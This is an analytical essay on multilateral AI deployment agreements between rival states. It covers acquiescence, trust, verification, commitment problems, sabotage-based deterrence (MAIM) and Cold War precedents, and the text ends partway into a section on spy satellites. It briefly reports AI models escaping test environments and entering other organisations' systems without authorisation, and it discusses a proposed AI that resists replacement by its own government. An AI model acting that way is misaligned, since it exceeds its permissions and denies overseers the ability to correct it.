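# Multilateral AI deployment agreements: acquiescence and trust between rival states

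## The problem of a rival about to deploy advanced AI

A multilateral AI deployment agreement is a proposed arrangement between states, including rivals, on when, how and for what purposes they may use advanced AI. "Advanced AI" roughly means systems that outperform people at most or all intellectual work. Several American companies say they are trying to build such systems.

Interest in multilateral AI deployment agreements comes from a worry about what one state could do if it deployed advanced AI first and alone. As Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint*, it might design new weapons, carry out devastating cyberattacks or meddle very skilfully in other countries' politics. Some writers expect such a state to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way in every field indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt this, because the state would first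 have to reduce the expected damage from a retaliatory attack to a level it could bear, and that requires many difficult technical conditions to hold at once. But they worry that a government that believed a rival was about to gain such an advantage might start a preventive war, whether or not the belief was right.

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, described what he called the "rival AI deployment problem". He supposes that a state has highly convincing evidence that a rival is more than 75% likely to be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and that the state thinks this may threaten its values or interests. Belfield sees three things the state could do.

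### Three responses

A state could acquiesce, which means accepting that the rival will deploy and doing nothing beyond perhaps a little arguing and cajoling. This avoids risking a conflict. But the rival then deploys on its own terms, and may skimp on safety precautions, misuse the system, or use it to entrench one set of values for a very long time ("value lock-in"). Belfield expects most low- and middle-income countries to acquiesce. He thinks great powers are unlikely to, though he finds some historical exceptions.

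A state facing such a rival could instead negotiate an agreement before deployment, with one rival, with all the major states or through the United Nations. An agreement would avoid both conflict and unilateral deployment. However, rivals may fail to agree on terms, and if they do agree, each still needs assurance that the other is complying.

The remaining option is to threaten coercion. Belfield includes sanctions, clandestine operations such as stealing or sabotaging the rival's system, and, at the extreme, the threat of military strikes on infrastructure. Coercion is attractive because a state can do it without anyone's consent, but it risks unintended escalation. Belfield also expects sanctions and sabotage to delay a determined rival more than stop it. He tentatively suggests that an agreement may be the least bad of the three options.

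Prominent analysts have since defended coercion. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would passively allow a rival to turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage the rival's project first. Other analysts think preventive conflict is much less likely, and Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of a wide range of opinion. Belfield does not treat the three responses as mutually exclusive, and a state that fears sabotage has one more reason to negotiate.

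### What counts as deployment

Development is the building and testing of a system. Belfield uses "deployment" to mean use that affects the world materially, economically or politically. His definition is broader than most people's would be. It includes releasing a system from a closed environment, acting on its recommendations, and starting a training run (the long computation that turns data into a working model) that is likely to produce advanced AI.

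The events of 2026 make it look sensible to count that last item as deployment, even though it resembles development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and problems have already occurred well before the external stage. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it explained that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow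 as the models become more capable. An agreement that applied only to public release would not cover any of these cases, but under the wider definition negotiators would have to say exactly which training runs are covered.

### The two clauses and the "short reflection"

Belfield's agreement would have two main clauses. No state could deploy its system until the system was provably aligned, and the states would agree on what it could be used for and what goals it could pursue.

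"Aligned" has a narrower sense here than in ordinary speech. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* gives two definitions, in which developers ensure either that a system is trying to do what they want or that it is in fact doing it. A system that tries but blunders would meet only the first. Belfield expects nearly every state to accept an alignment clause, since almost nobody wants a powerful system that pursues its own aims.

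The word "provably" makes the clause hard to satisfy. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI describes safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks) as an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult. Even a good safety case falls short of a proof. Taken literally, the clause would currently forbid any deployment it covered, so states would have to settle on a lower standard. Belfield himself says the clause needs more clarity on how anyone could demonstrate alignment.

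He thinks the clause on uses and goals deserves far more attention than it has received. Few people would object to drug discovery, clean energy or animated films, while most of the world would reject promoting a totalitarian ideology. Many uses fall between these extremes. Research in fundamental physics could lead to new weapons as well as new energy sources, and even asteroid deflection has military uses. Preventing global catastrophes, which people worried about AI might consider the top priority, could also be contentious because it might involve surveillance and interference in other states' affairs.

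Alignment alone does not protect a rival state, because an aligned system does what its developer wants, which may be exactly what the rival fears. The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, so in a loose sense both were "aligned" with human values, yet they came close to war because they bargained badly.

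Belfield calls the negotiation over uses and goals the "short reflection", after the "long reflection" described by the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. The long reflection is an extended period in which humanity would think through what it values before doing anything irreversible. Belfield argues that some of this thinking has to happen before advanced AI is deployed, because rival states will already care about the goals, whereas supporters of the long reflection often picture it coming after deployment. In his sequence, development comes first, followed by the short reflection and an agreement, then deployment, and finally the long reflection.

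### Acquiescence, trust, verification and the commitment problem

Suppose that state A promises state B to use its new system only for medical research.

B *acquiesces* if it lets A go ahead without resisting, whether or not it approves. B can protest at the United Nations and still acquiesce, as long as it doesn't impose sanctions or sabotage anything.

*Trust* is B's estimate of the probability that A prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting B, and so will keep a promise it could break. This definition follows the political scientist Andrew Kydd's 2005 book on trust, which Wheeler (2008) quotes and criticises. A weak state can acquiesce without any trust, simply because it cannot resist.

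*Verification* means gathering and judging evidence about whether A is keeping its word. For example, B might send inspectors to A's data centres to look for weapons research.

Even if the inspectors find nothing and B thinks well of A's present leaders, B may still hesitate. In five years the system may have made A so much stronger that B could not stop A from using it for weapons. A may be sincere today and still have no way to bind its future government. This is the *commitment problem*: a promise is hard to believe when the promiser will later have the power and the motive to break it.

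Powell (2006) set out the general form of this problem in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showing that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war even between states that know everything relevant about each other. Both states would prefer some peaceful bargains to fighting, but neither can guarantee that it will keep them later. Verification alone does not solve this, because inspectors can check what A is doing now but not what it will do in the future. AI may produce an extreme case. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that a state with a decisive strategic advantage by definition cannot be punished for breaking earlier agreements. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change along with power, since governments get new leaders and existing leaders may develop new ambitions once nobody can stop them.

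Belfield concludes that any multilaterally agreed deployment would probably involve some degree of acquiescence and trust. This is in tension with his earlier claim that states are unlikely to take each other's commitments simply on trust, and that doing so would be closer to acquiescence than to agreement. If the earlier claim is right, a signed agreement that depends on trust starts to look like acquiescence.

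Belfield does not reconcile these two remarks, but they are consistent if they concern different amounts of trust. If B has only A's word and no way to check it, B has in practice accepted whatever A decides to do. If B has inspectors in most of A's data centres, it relies on A's word only for the rest, and it can still react to what the inspectors find. No system of checks is complete, so B always has to take something on trust. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that major powers also need a minimum of trust before they can agree to verify each other. Belfield does not say how much can be left to trust before an agreement becomes acquiescence. He offers several ideas for monitoring, but says it is unclear to him whether they could solve the commitment problem well enough.

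### Four assumptions, and how they look in December 2026

Belfield bases this on four simplifying assumptions. He says he does not find all of them likely, but chose them because they sharpen the tensions.

He assumes a single system that arrives suddenly, though he guessed that progress would be more continuous, and so far he has been right. Competing companies release new models every few months, each somewhat better than the last, and no single release has been the sudden arrival he assumes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. But a jump could still come. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a recent report that Anthropic is using AI to speed up its model development considerably has raised concern that companies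 are nearing the point where AI builds more powerful AI by itself. If that happened, seven months could be a very long lead. The assumption fits a possible near future better than the present. Until then, an agreement would have to set a capability threshold, since there is no obvious moment to negotiate about.

The assumption that states are in charge fits worst, at least in the United States. In August OpenAI itself, rather than the government, decided to slow its training. On September 29 President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026), but it creates no new legal requirements. Several bills are circulating in Congress,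 but there is no consensus yet on what a final law would contain (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

Patell and Guest think the role of companies matters less than it appears to. Governments can buy strategic capabilities from firms that stay independent, and the Pentagon has already made awards to four leading developers with a ceiling of $200 million. Government and industry may also draw closer together. Calls for state control are common enough that the R Street Institute published a rebuttal, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Rivals may also assume the state is behind a company, whether or not it is. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. These are fair points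 about whom rivals will fear, but they are weaker on who can keep a promise. A government that signed a deployment agreement today would be making commitments on behalf of companies whose training runs it does not control.

Worried rivals are much easier to find now than when Belfield wrote, when he thought almost no policymakers paid advanced AI much attention. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire human-level AI, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites as a sign that many Americans believe a race has begun. In November 2026 a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset led both parties to push for tighter controls on chip exports, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Most of this worry is about falling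 behind. Belfield's problem arises fully only when a government believes that its rival's next system endangers its survival, and a government can want to win a race without believing that.

The remaining assumption is that states know how far along their rivals are. Belfield gives reasons to doubt this, including that the United States overestimated Nazi Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb and was then surprised by how quickly the Soviet Union built one. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed such wrong estimates for the haste of their own work, and Western observers have tended to overrate Chinese AI. Satellites can show roughly how much computing capacity a country has but not what is running on it, and outsiders will know even less if companies keep their best models in-house for longer. One state may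 also know more than the other. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, it is entirely possible that China is stealing the trained models of American companies, which would give it fuller access to them than the US government has.

In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a state unsure of its rival's progress hurries to deploy, while one with reliable evidence that the rival is far behind can wait and work on safety. But better information might also prompt a state to attack sooner, if it learned that its rival was closer to deployment than it had thought.

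## Why an agreed deployment needs the acquiescence of those who could resist it

Each party to an agreed deployment has to accept something different. The leading state has to accept limits on a system it could otherwise use as it liked. Its main rivals have to accept that a government they fear will deploy the system. Most other countries have to accept rules they did little to write.

An agreed deployment can survive without every state's approval, as long as no state able to wreck it decides to do so. Such a state need not be good at AI. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects, because it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise think that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.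 A deal between Washington and Beijing could therefore fail because of a third country that has many missiles, even if its AI programme is weak.

Acquiescence falls between consent and submission. A state consents when it approves of an arrangement and commits to it, usually by signing, and it submits when someone threatens it with something worse than giving in. In practice the boundaries are not sharp. Delaney, for instance, writes that the United States might "acquiesce" if Chinese attacks forced it to slow its AI development, which is close to submission. The difference matters mostly because it affects how long the acceptance lasts, since a state that gave in to a threat has a reason to resume resisting once the threat fades.

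### Silence in international law

Lawyers use "acquiescence" more narrowly, to mean that a state kept silent when the circumstances called for a protest and may therefore have lost its right to object.

The best-known example is *Temple of Preah Vihear*, a case before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. In 1908 France sent Siam, now Thailand, frontier maps that French officers had drawn at Siam's request. One map put the temple on the Cambodian side. Thailand later argued that the frontier should have followed the watershed, which it said would have given it the temple. But Siam's interior minister had thanked the French for the maps and asked for fifteen more copies of each. Thailand did not question the map with France or Cambodia until 1958, although its own survey in the 1930s had pointed to a discrepancy. The ICJ (1962) held that the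 circumstances had "called for some reaction, within a reasonable period", and that Siam had accepted the map by staying silent.

In *Gulf of Maine* (1984), by contrast, a chamber of the ICJ found that the United States had not acquiesced in Canada's claim to a stretch of seabed. Canada had been issuing oil and gas permits there since 1964, and the United States, which also claimed the area, did not clearly object until November 1969. The judges thought the delay imprudent, but they found the silence too brief and American conduct too unclear to count as acceptance. They also refused to let Canada rely on a letter from an official at the US Bureau of Land Management, who had no authority to settle a boundary.

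Chinese scholars read the doctrine in much the same way. In *国际法中的默认及其在司法实践中的认定与效力*, a study of how courts identify acquiescence and what effect they give it, Huang and Zhang (2024) draw three requirements from 18 cases between 1909 and 2008: the silence must last for some time, the state must have had a way of learning the facts, and it must have been able and expected to react. In a later dispute between Somalia and Kenya, the ICJ also required the state making the claim to have maintained it publicly and consistently over a significant period, according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog.

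Silence is a poor basis for an AI agreement. A state cannot legally acquiesce to a deployment that its rival has kept secret. In *Gulf of Maine*, five years of silence were too short to establish acquiescence, and AI companies release new models every few months. A government can also protect its legal position by protesting in a short diplomatic note, then do nothing to stop the other side. It has then acquiesced politically but not legally, and political acquiescence is what matters for whether a deployment goes ahead peacefully. Because protesting takes so little effort, a leading state also learns little from a protest about whether its rival will resist.

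### When a rival will acquiesce

Whether a rival able to resist will acquiesce depends on what it expects from each course. Let q be the chance, in the rival's estimate, that the leader keeps the agreed terms. The terms are worth A to the rival if the leader keeps them and L if the leader breaks them. Coercion would bring the rival a result worth W on average, allowing for the chance that it fails, and would cost it c. The rival acquiesces if

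qA + (1 − q)L ≥ W − c

The left side is what it can expect from going along with the deployment, and the right side is what it can expect from resisting. As long as kept terms are worth more than broken ones, the inequality holds exactly when q is at least (W − c − L) / (A − L).

Suppose that A is 60, L is 0, W is 50 and c is 20. Resisting is then worth 30, so the rival acquiesces only if it thinks the leader is at least 50% likely to keep its word. These numbers are purely illustrative, as nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real state. They do show which changes make acquiescence easier or harder:

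| Change to the example | Lowest q at which the rival acquiesces |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Coercion costs more (c = 35) | 0.25 |
| The terms are better for the rival (A = 80) | 0.38 |
| Coercion works better (W = 60) | 0.67 |
| Broken terms are much worse (L = −40) | 0.70 |

If resisting is worth no more to a state than L, what it would get if the leader cheated, the state goes along even when it is sure the leader will cheat. Many small countries are probably in this position. If resisting is worth more than A, what the state would get if the leader kept the agreement, even a fully believable promise is not enough, and the leader has to offer better terms.

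A bargain over advanced AI differs most from an ordinary one in the value of L. A government that thinks broken terms would mean the end of its state might set L at −1,000, and it would need to be 97% sure that the leader would keep the terms. This does not automatically make coercion attractive. If sabotage only delays the leader's system, the same disaster may follow a year or two later, perhaps with an angrier leader, so W falls too.

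Checks and penalties can raise q, the chance that the leader keeps the terms, above the rival's level of trust. A leader that would like to cheat may still comply if it expects inspectors to catch it and other states to punish it. Where the rival can neither check nor punish, it can judge q only by how willing it thinks the leader is to keep the terms. Acquiescence then depends on trust for any state that would otherwise do better by resisting.

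### How a shift in power undermines the promise

So far q has been a single number. But deployment may itself lower it, because a leader that becomes dominant can rewrite the terms.

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gave the standard account of this problem. In his model, one of two states is about to become stronger. In each period, the rising state demands a share of what they are disputing, and the declining state can either acquiesce or go to war. Both fully know each other's strength and motives, but no third party can hold the rising state to a bargain later.

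An example with invented numbers shows how severe this can be. Suppose the disputed stakes are worth 1 a year, and each state values next year's gains at 90% of this year's, so that owning everything for ever is worth 10. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war now, and fighting would reduce its gains by 1 whether it won or lost. Fighting now is therefore worth 4 (0.5 × 10 − 1). Next year its chance of winning will fall to 10%, and fighting will be worth nothing (0.1 × 10 − 1). From then on the rising state can demand everything, because the declining state will do no better by fighting. The rising state can therefore credibly offer at most all of this year's stakes, worth 1. The declining state attacks, even though an even split for ever would have given it 5.

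Fearon's general condition for such an attack is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, δ is the weight both states put on the next period, and c is the declining state's cost of war. In the example, the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.01.

The declining state in this model fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger; it does not expect an invasion. Fearon attributes the lack of trust to the situation rather than to the rival's character, since any government with that much leverage would be tempted to use it. Good relations and honest leaders would therefore raise q less than one might hope. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's analysis to AI and concludes that commitment problems especially increase the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state gets superintelligence.

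Repeated dealings often solve problems of this kind, because a state that cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to explain why they might not here. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, neither can rely on punishing a betrayal, because the victim will be dead. A state that permanently lost its ability to resist would be similarly unable to punish a betrayal.

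Powell (2006) found the general rule behind several such models. Bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what there is to divide minus what each side could secure by force. For very patient states this reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning and d is the share of the stakes that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the stakes, bargaining fails when that chance falls by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half of them, no fall is large enough to make bargaining fail.

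This is reassuring about deliberate nuclear war, which would destroy far more than half of what the two sides value, but less so about sabotage. A cyberattack on a data centre destroys very little, so by this reasoning even a modest expected loss of power could justify one. The comparison is imperfect because, in these models, war settles the dispute for good, while a damaged data centre can be rebuilt.

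### What could keep the terms in force after deployment

Some remedies prevent the leader from becoming dominant. Fearon notes that a rising state can benefit from limiting its new strength or transferring some of it, because it may then avoid an attack. Great powers in Europe used to do something similar when one of them gained territory and let the others take "compensation" elsewhere. For AI, the leader could let its rivals keep up by sharing access or slowing down. Delaney observes that China is threatened by the gap in capabilities, since no level of AI would make the United States supreme if Chinese systems stayed nearly as good. But more governments would then have very powerful systems, and each could misuse its own or lose control of it.

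The leader could also deploy in stages, widening the permitted uses only after the other parties had seen how the last stage went. Fearon found that bargaining over territory need not break down if states can likewise hand over land in small enough pieces, adjusting the balance as they go. War becomes possible when even the smallest feasible transfer would cause a big jump in one side's military chances. Staged deployment would therefore help if AI capabilities grew steadily, but would help much less if one training run produced a sudden leap.

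A rival's nuclear weapons may give it some protection even without an agreement. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every warhead, because states can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and dozens of weapons might survive an attempt. He also distinguishes a state that can get its way from one that can do so with almost nothing to lose. If the United States were only in the first position, it might still keep its word to China, because crushing China could put American cities at risk, sacrifice gains from trade and divert resources from America's own rapid growth. This seems to me the most underrated reason to expect q to stay above zero.

 

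These remedies all leave the leader less than fully dominant, but Delaney suggests one that might work even if it were. The United States could write two rules into its specifications, the documents that set out how an AI model should behave. Its AI systems must not help overthrow foreign governments, and they must block any attempt to build an AI without that safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such a tight constraint. China would also need convincing that the systems behaved as specified. And a system that resists its own government's attempts to replace it would be very hard to correct if its training had gone wrong.

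### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If rivals do not believe that any terms would last, they may turn to coercion. Hendrycks and Khoja defend threats of sabotage, an idea from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage would start with covert interference in training runs and could escalate to physical attacks on data centres.

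MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to disable a rival's AI project before the rival can finish it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat therefore works even if the victim can't prove who was responsible. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They also want governments to discuss their red lines, agree on steps of escalation, avoid drastically hardening their projects against sabotage, and gradually add verification.

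Delaney breaks the prediction into three parts, with the United States as leader and China as challenger. He puts the chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment at about 70%. If it did, he gives about a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives another 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. The estimates are personal judgements, but they show that MAIM could fail at several points.

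Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argue that a state which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. David Abecassis makes a similar point. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a defiant state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that its defiance would confirm its hostile intentions and justify stronger measures. Their reply is a good argument that sabotage could slow a determined state, but a weaker one that the state would choose to stop, because stopping would have to offer some benefit over being sabotaged. A rival's promise to stop as well would be one such benefit, but the two states would then already have an agreement.

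A government would also need to know when to strike. Jason Ross Arnold warns that states can see little of each other's progress and that sudden advances might catch them off guard, while Abecassis thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right about the second point, but a government that has prepared its attacks in advance and told its officials when to launch them could act faster on a false alarm than one that has not.

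Rehman and his colleagues also call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defence because, in their view, the real aggressor is the state seeking total dominance. Their argument depends on other states being able to recognise such a state. From outside, a company training a larger model to sell to businesses may look much like a government preparing to dominate the world.

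*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is broadly sympathetic to deterrence but raises a problem with its stability. Sabotage would probably slow AI development without permanently halting it, and the leader could use the time to harden its projects. If cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, only the threat of ballistic missile strikes would be left. To avoid this, the leader must deliberately stay vulnerable. Delaney accordingly lists two policies for people who favour MAIM: building data centres away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, and forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity. The second would also make the leader's most valuable systems easier for criminals and other governments to steal.

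Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to accept intrusive verification only if they have a strong reason, and think fear of sabotage could be that reason. They do not offer MAIM as a substitute for agreement.

### Whether threats bring the leader to negotiate

A reader of Belfield's essay made a blunter version of this argument to explain why the leading state would agree to any limits, which Belfield had said little about. The reader argued that other countries could credibly threaten to invade before the system was deployed, after which invasion might become impossible, and that this threat would make the leading state negotiate in good faith.

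A leading state that expects no resistance can simply deploy, and has little apparent reason to give up much in a negotiation. Consistent with this view, Delaney expects the United States to back down because the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and because a settlement in which both countries survived as major powers would meet most American objectives.

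A threat to invade a nuclear-armed state is not believable, however, and a threat of sabotage is only somewhat more so. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so Washington might assume that China was bluffing. Fearon explains that talk alone rarely settles such doubts, because a state that would not fight has an incentive to claim that it would. In July 1914 Germany's foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia's warnings that it would fight had little effect on Berlin. A threat is convincing only if a bluffing state would be reluctant to make it, and actions that meet this test, such as mobilising troops, often carry a real risk of war.

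A stronger threat also makes the threatening state harder to satisfy. In the earlier example, raising the value of coercion from 50 to 60 raised the lowest acceptable q from 0.50 to 0.67. The leader would have to become more trustworthy, or improve the terms from 60 to 80 to bring that minimum back to 0.50. So a threat can make the leader more willing to sign while making its rival less willing to accept what the leader can credibly offer. The law is also an obstacle, because under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter.

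The leading state may accept limits because it fears losing control of its own system, as well as because it fears attack. Delaney suggests that an American government could present a slowdown as a response to its own safety concerns, which would be easier to defend at home than giving in to China. He also expects that a China worried enough to attack would be willing to restrain its own AI development in exchange.

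The threat's most serious weakness is its timing. It is strongest before deployment, when the leader is deciding whether to sign, and it may disappear afterwards, when the leader is deciding whether to comply. The reader who proposed the threat conceded this, and added that the problem of credible commitment would become prominent once the leader was negotiating in good faith.

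## When states have accepted a rival's threatening new capability, and when they have attacked it

Since 1945, several governments have seen a rival come close to acquiring a weapon they thought they could not tolerate. Few of them attacked. More often, they considered it, decided against it and adapted. In some cases, the records of their reasoning are now public.

### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, far sooner than Washington had thought possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. The United States still had a large lead in atomic weapons, which gave it a reason to strike before the Soviets caught up.

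The historian Gian Gentile writes that American leaders were often cryptic about preventive war, because striking first went against a powerful national ideal, but a few were blunt. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested that the country consider "a war of aggression for peace", and the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson for a similar proposal. Time's *Background For War* reported that ordinary Americans kept discussing the idea even after President Truman had silenced officials.

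In April 1950 the National Security Council's *NSC 68* compared four courses: carrying on as before, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, going to war, and rapidly building up strength. It rejected war mainly because a quick victory seemed unlikely. The United States could attack effectively only with atomic weapons, and the paper estimated that this would not make Moscow surrender. Soviet forces could still overrun most of Eurasia, including the Western European countries that the war was meant to protect. The paper also argued that a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" at home and would make a stable peace harder to build. It made an exception only for a strike to counter an attack already on its way.

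The United States chose a military build-up instead of preventive war. The chapter *NSC-68* in *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the official Paul Nitze, recounts that Truman approved the strategy only after the Korean War broke out, and that he decided to triple the next year's defence budget. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) confirms that neither Truman nor his successor Eisenhower chose preventive war.

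Trust played almost no part in this. The drafters presumed that Moscow would sign an agreement only if it could gain by cheating on it. They acquiesced because they expected an attack to achieve little and believed they had until about 1954 to prepare for the worst.

### China's bomb and the approach to Moscow

In the early 1960s the United States faced the same choice over China. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the decade. Kennedy mused aloud about an "anonymous airplane" destroying China's few nuclear facilities.

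In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified documents to show that US officials drew up plans for air strikes on China's nuclear program and discussed commando raids with Taiwan, although McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security assistant, had dismissed such discussions in retrospect as "talk".

In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. The options ranged from diplomatic pressure to sabotage, blockade and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. The Chiefs thought it unrealistic for the United States to use open force without Soviet help, because China might retaliate and might break any promise it made under duress. But they thought air strikes with Soviet cooperation might produce "quick acquiescence" instead of escalation.

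The United States therefore approached the Soviet Union about the Chinese nuclear programme. Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963, but Dobrynin refused to discuss it. In July Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev avoided the question and predicted that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained, because countries without them shouted the loudest. Plotting with the United States against a fellow communist state would also have been politically untenable for him.

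The military options looked worse the more closely officials studied them. When Taiwan's security chief proposed a raid, Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly that far into China without being shot down. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing, but it required a great many sorties, and they also proposed studying a nuclear attack.

Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, did the most to change the debate. In October 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter the real balance of power in Asia, since American forces could strike China but China could not strike the United States. He expected Chinese leaders to stay cautious. In April 1964 he judged that an attack would remove India's immediate reason to build its own bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But the United States might not know where all the targets were, and a successful attack would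 delay China's program by perhaps four or five years, by which time China would probably have rebuilt underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and much of the world would blame Washington.

On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson agreed with his advisers that it was better to let China test a nuclear bomb than to launch an unprovoked attack alone. They kept open the option of bombing China's nuclear sites if war broke out for other reasons. Johnson was running as the peace candidate in an election only weeks away, though Burr and Richelson think nobody can say how much that affected the decision. Bundy raised the issue with Dobrynin again and found that he took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on October 16.

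The test showed how little American officials had known about China's program. Analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and had mistaken a fuel plant at Baotou for the reactor that would produce the plutonium. The Chinese had used enriched uranium. The CIA thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule, but it had already produced enough for the bomb.

The US government had also been preparing to accept a nuclear-armed China. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) reproduces a State Department plan from September 1962 to play down a Chinese test in the world's press, partly through unsigned articles supplied by the CIA. When the test came, most countries reacted calmly, although Taiwan's leader demanded air strikes.

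Acceptance of the Chinese bomb was not final. In 1965 Nitze, by then Navy Secretary, and other navy officials proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage, although China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s. In 1969, while Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, Moscow itself threatened the Chinese nuclear programme. But China did not use its bomb to attack its neighbours, and Burr and Richelson judge that an American attack would have done far more harm than good.

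### Britain and the rise of the United States

Britain accepted being replaced by the United States as the strongest power in the Americas and eventually the world, a larger change than a rival gaining a single weapon. In 1895 President Cleveland demanded that Britain submit a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana to arbitration, and hinted at war. Lord Salisbury's government first refused and then agreed. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America, and over the next few years it withdrew most of its warships from American waters.

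Not all British leaders liked this. Salisbury wrote in 1902 that Britain might have reduced American power to a manageable level by intervening in the Civil War, and that such a chance does not come twice. But Canada was almost impossible to defend, and Britain had more pressing rivals in Germany, France and Russia. Britain also lost little by its concessions, since the arbitrators gave British Guiana most of the disputed land. Britain did not formally accept naval parity with the United States until 1922, more than 25 years after the Venezuelan crisis.

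This is one of 16 cases from the past 500 years, examined by the political scientist Graham Allison in *Destined for War* (2017), in which a rising power challenged a ruling one. Twelve ended in war, and four, including this one, ended peacefully.

Critics object to how Allison chose and divided the cases. Joseph Nye, also a political scientist, pointed out that Britain let Prussia create a powerful German empire in the nineteenth century and fought Germany only in 1914. This history could count as one case or two, and counting the peaceful decades separately would lower the share of wars. With only 16 cases, a few such decisions change the result considerably.

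The count is also a poor measure of preventive attack, because it includes wars that the rising power started. Japan, the rising power in Allison's case from the 1930s and 1940s, attacked the United States in 1941. His figure suggests that shifts of power are dangerous, but it does not mean that the United States and China have a 75% chance of war.

### Accepting satellites overhead

The Soviet Union's acceptance of American spy satellites matters most for a deployment agreement, because later arms control depended on it.

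Soviet leaders had long treated secrecy as a defence. In 1955 they turned down Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal, which would have let each country photograph the other from the air. They protested when American U-2 spy planes began crossing their territory the following year, and in May 1960 they shot one down. That August the United States recovered its first film from a CORONA reconnaissance satellite.

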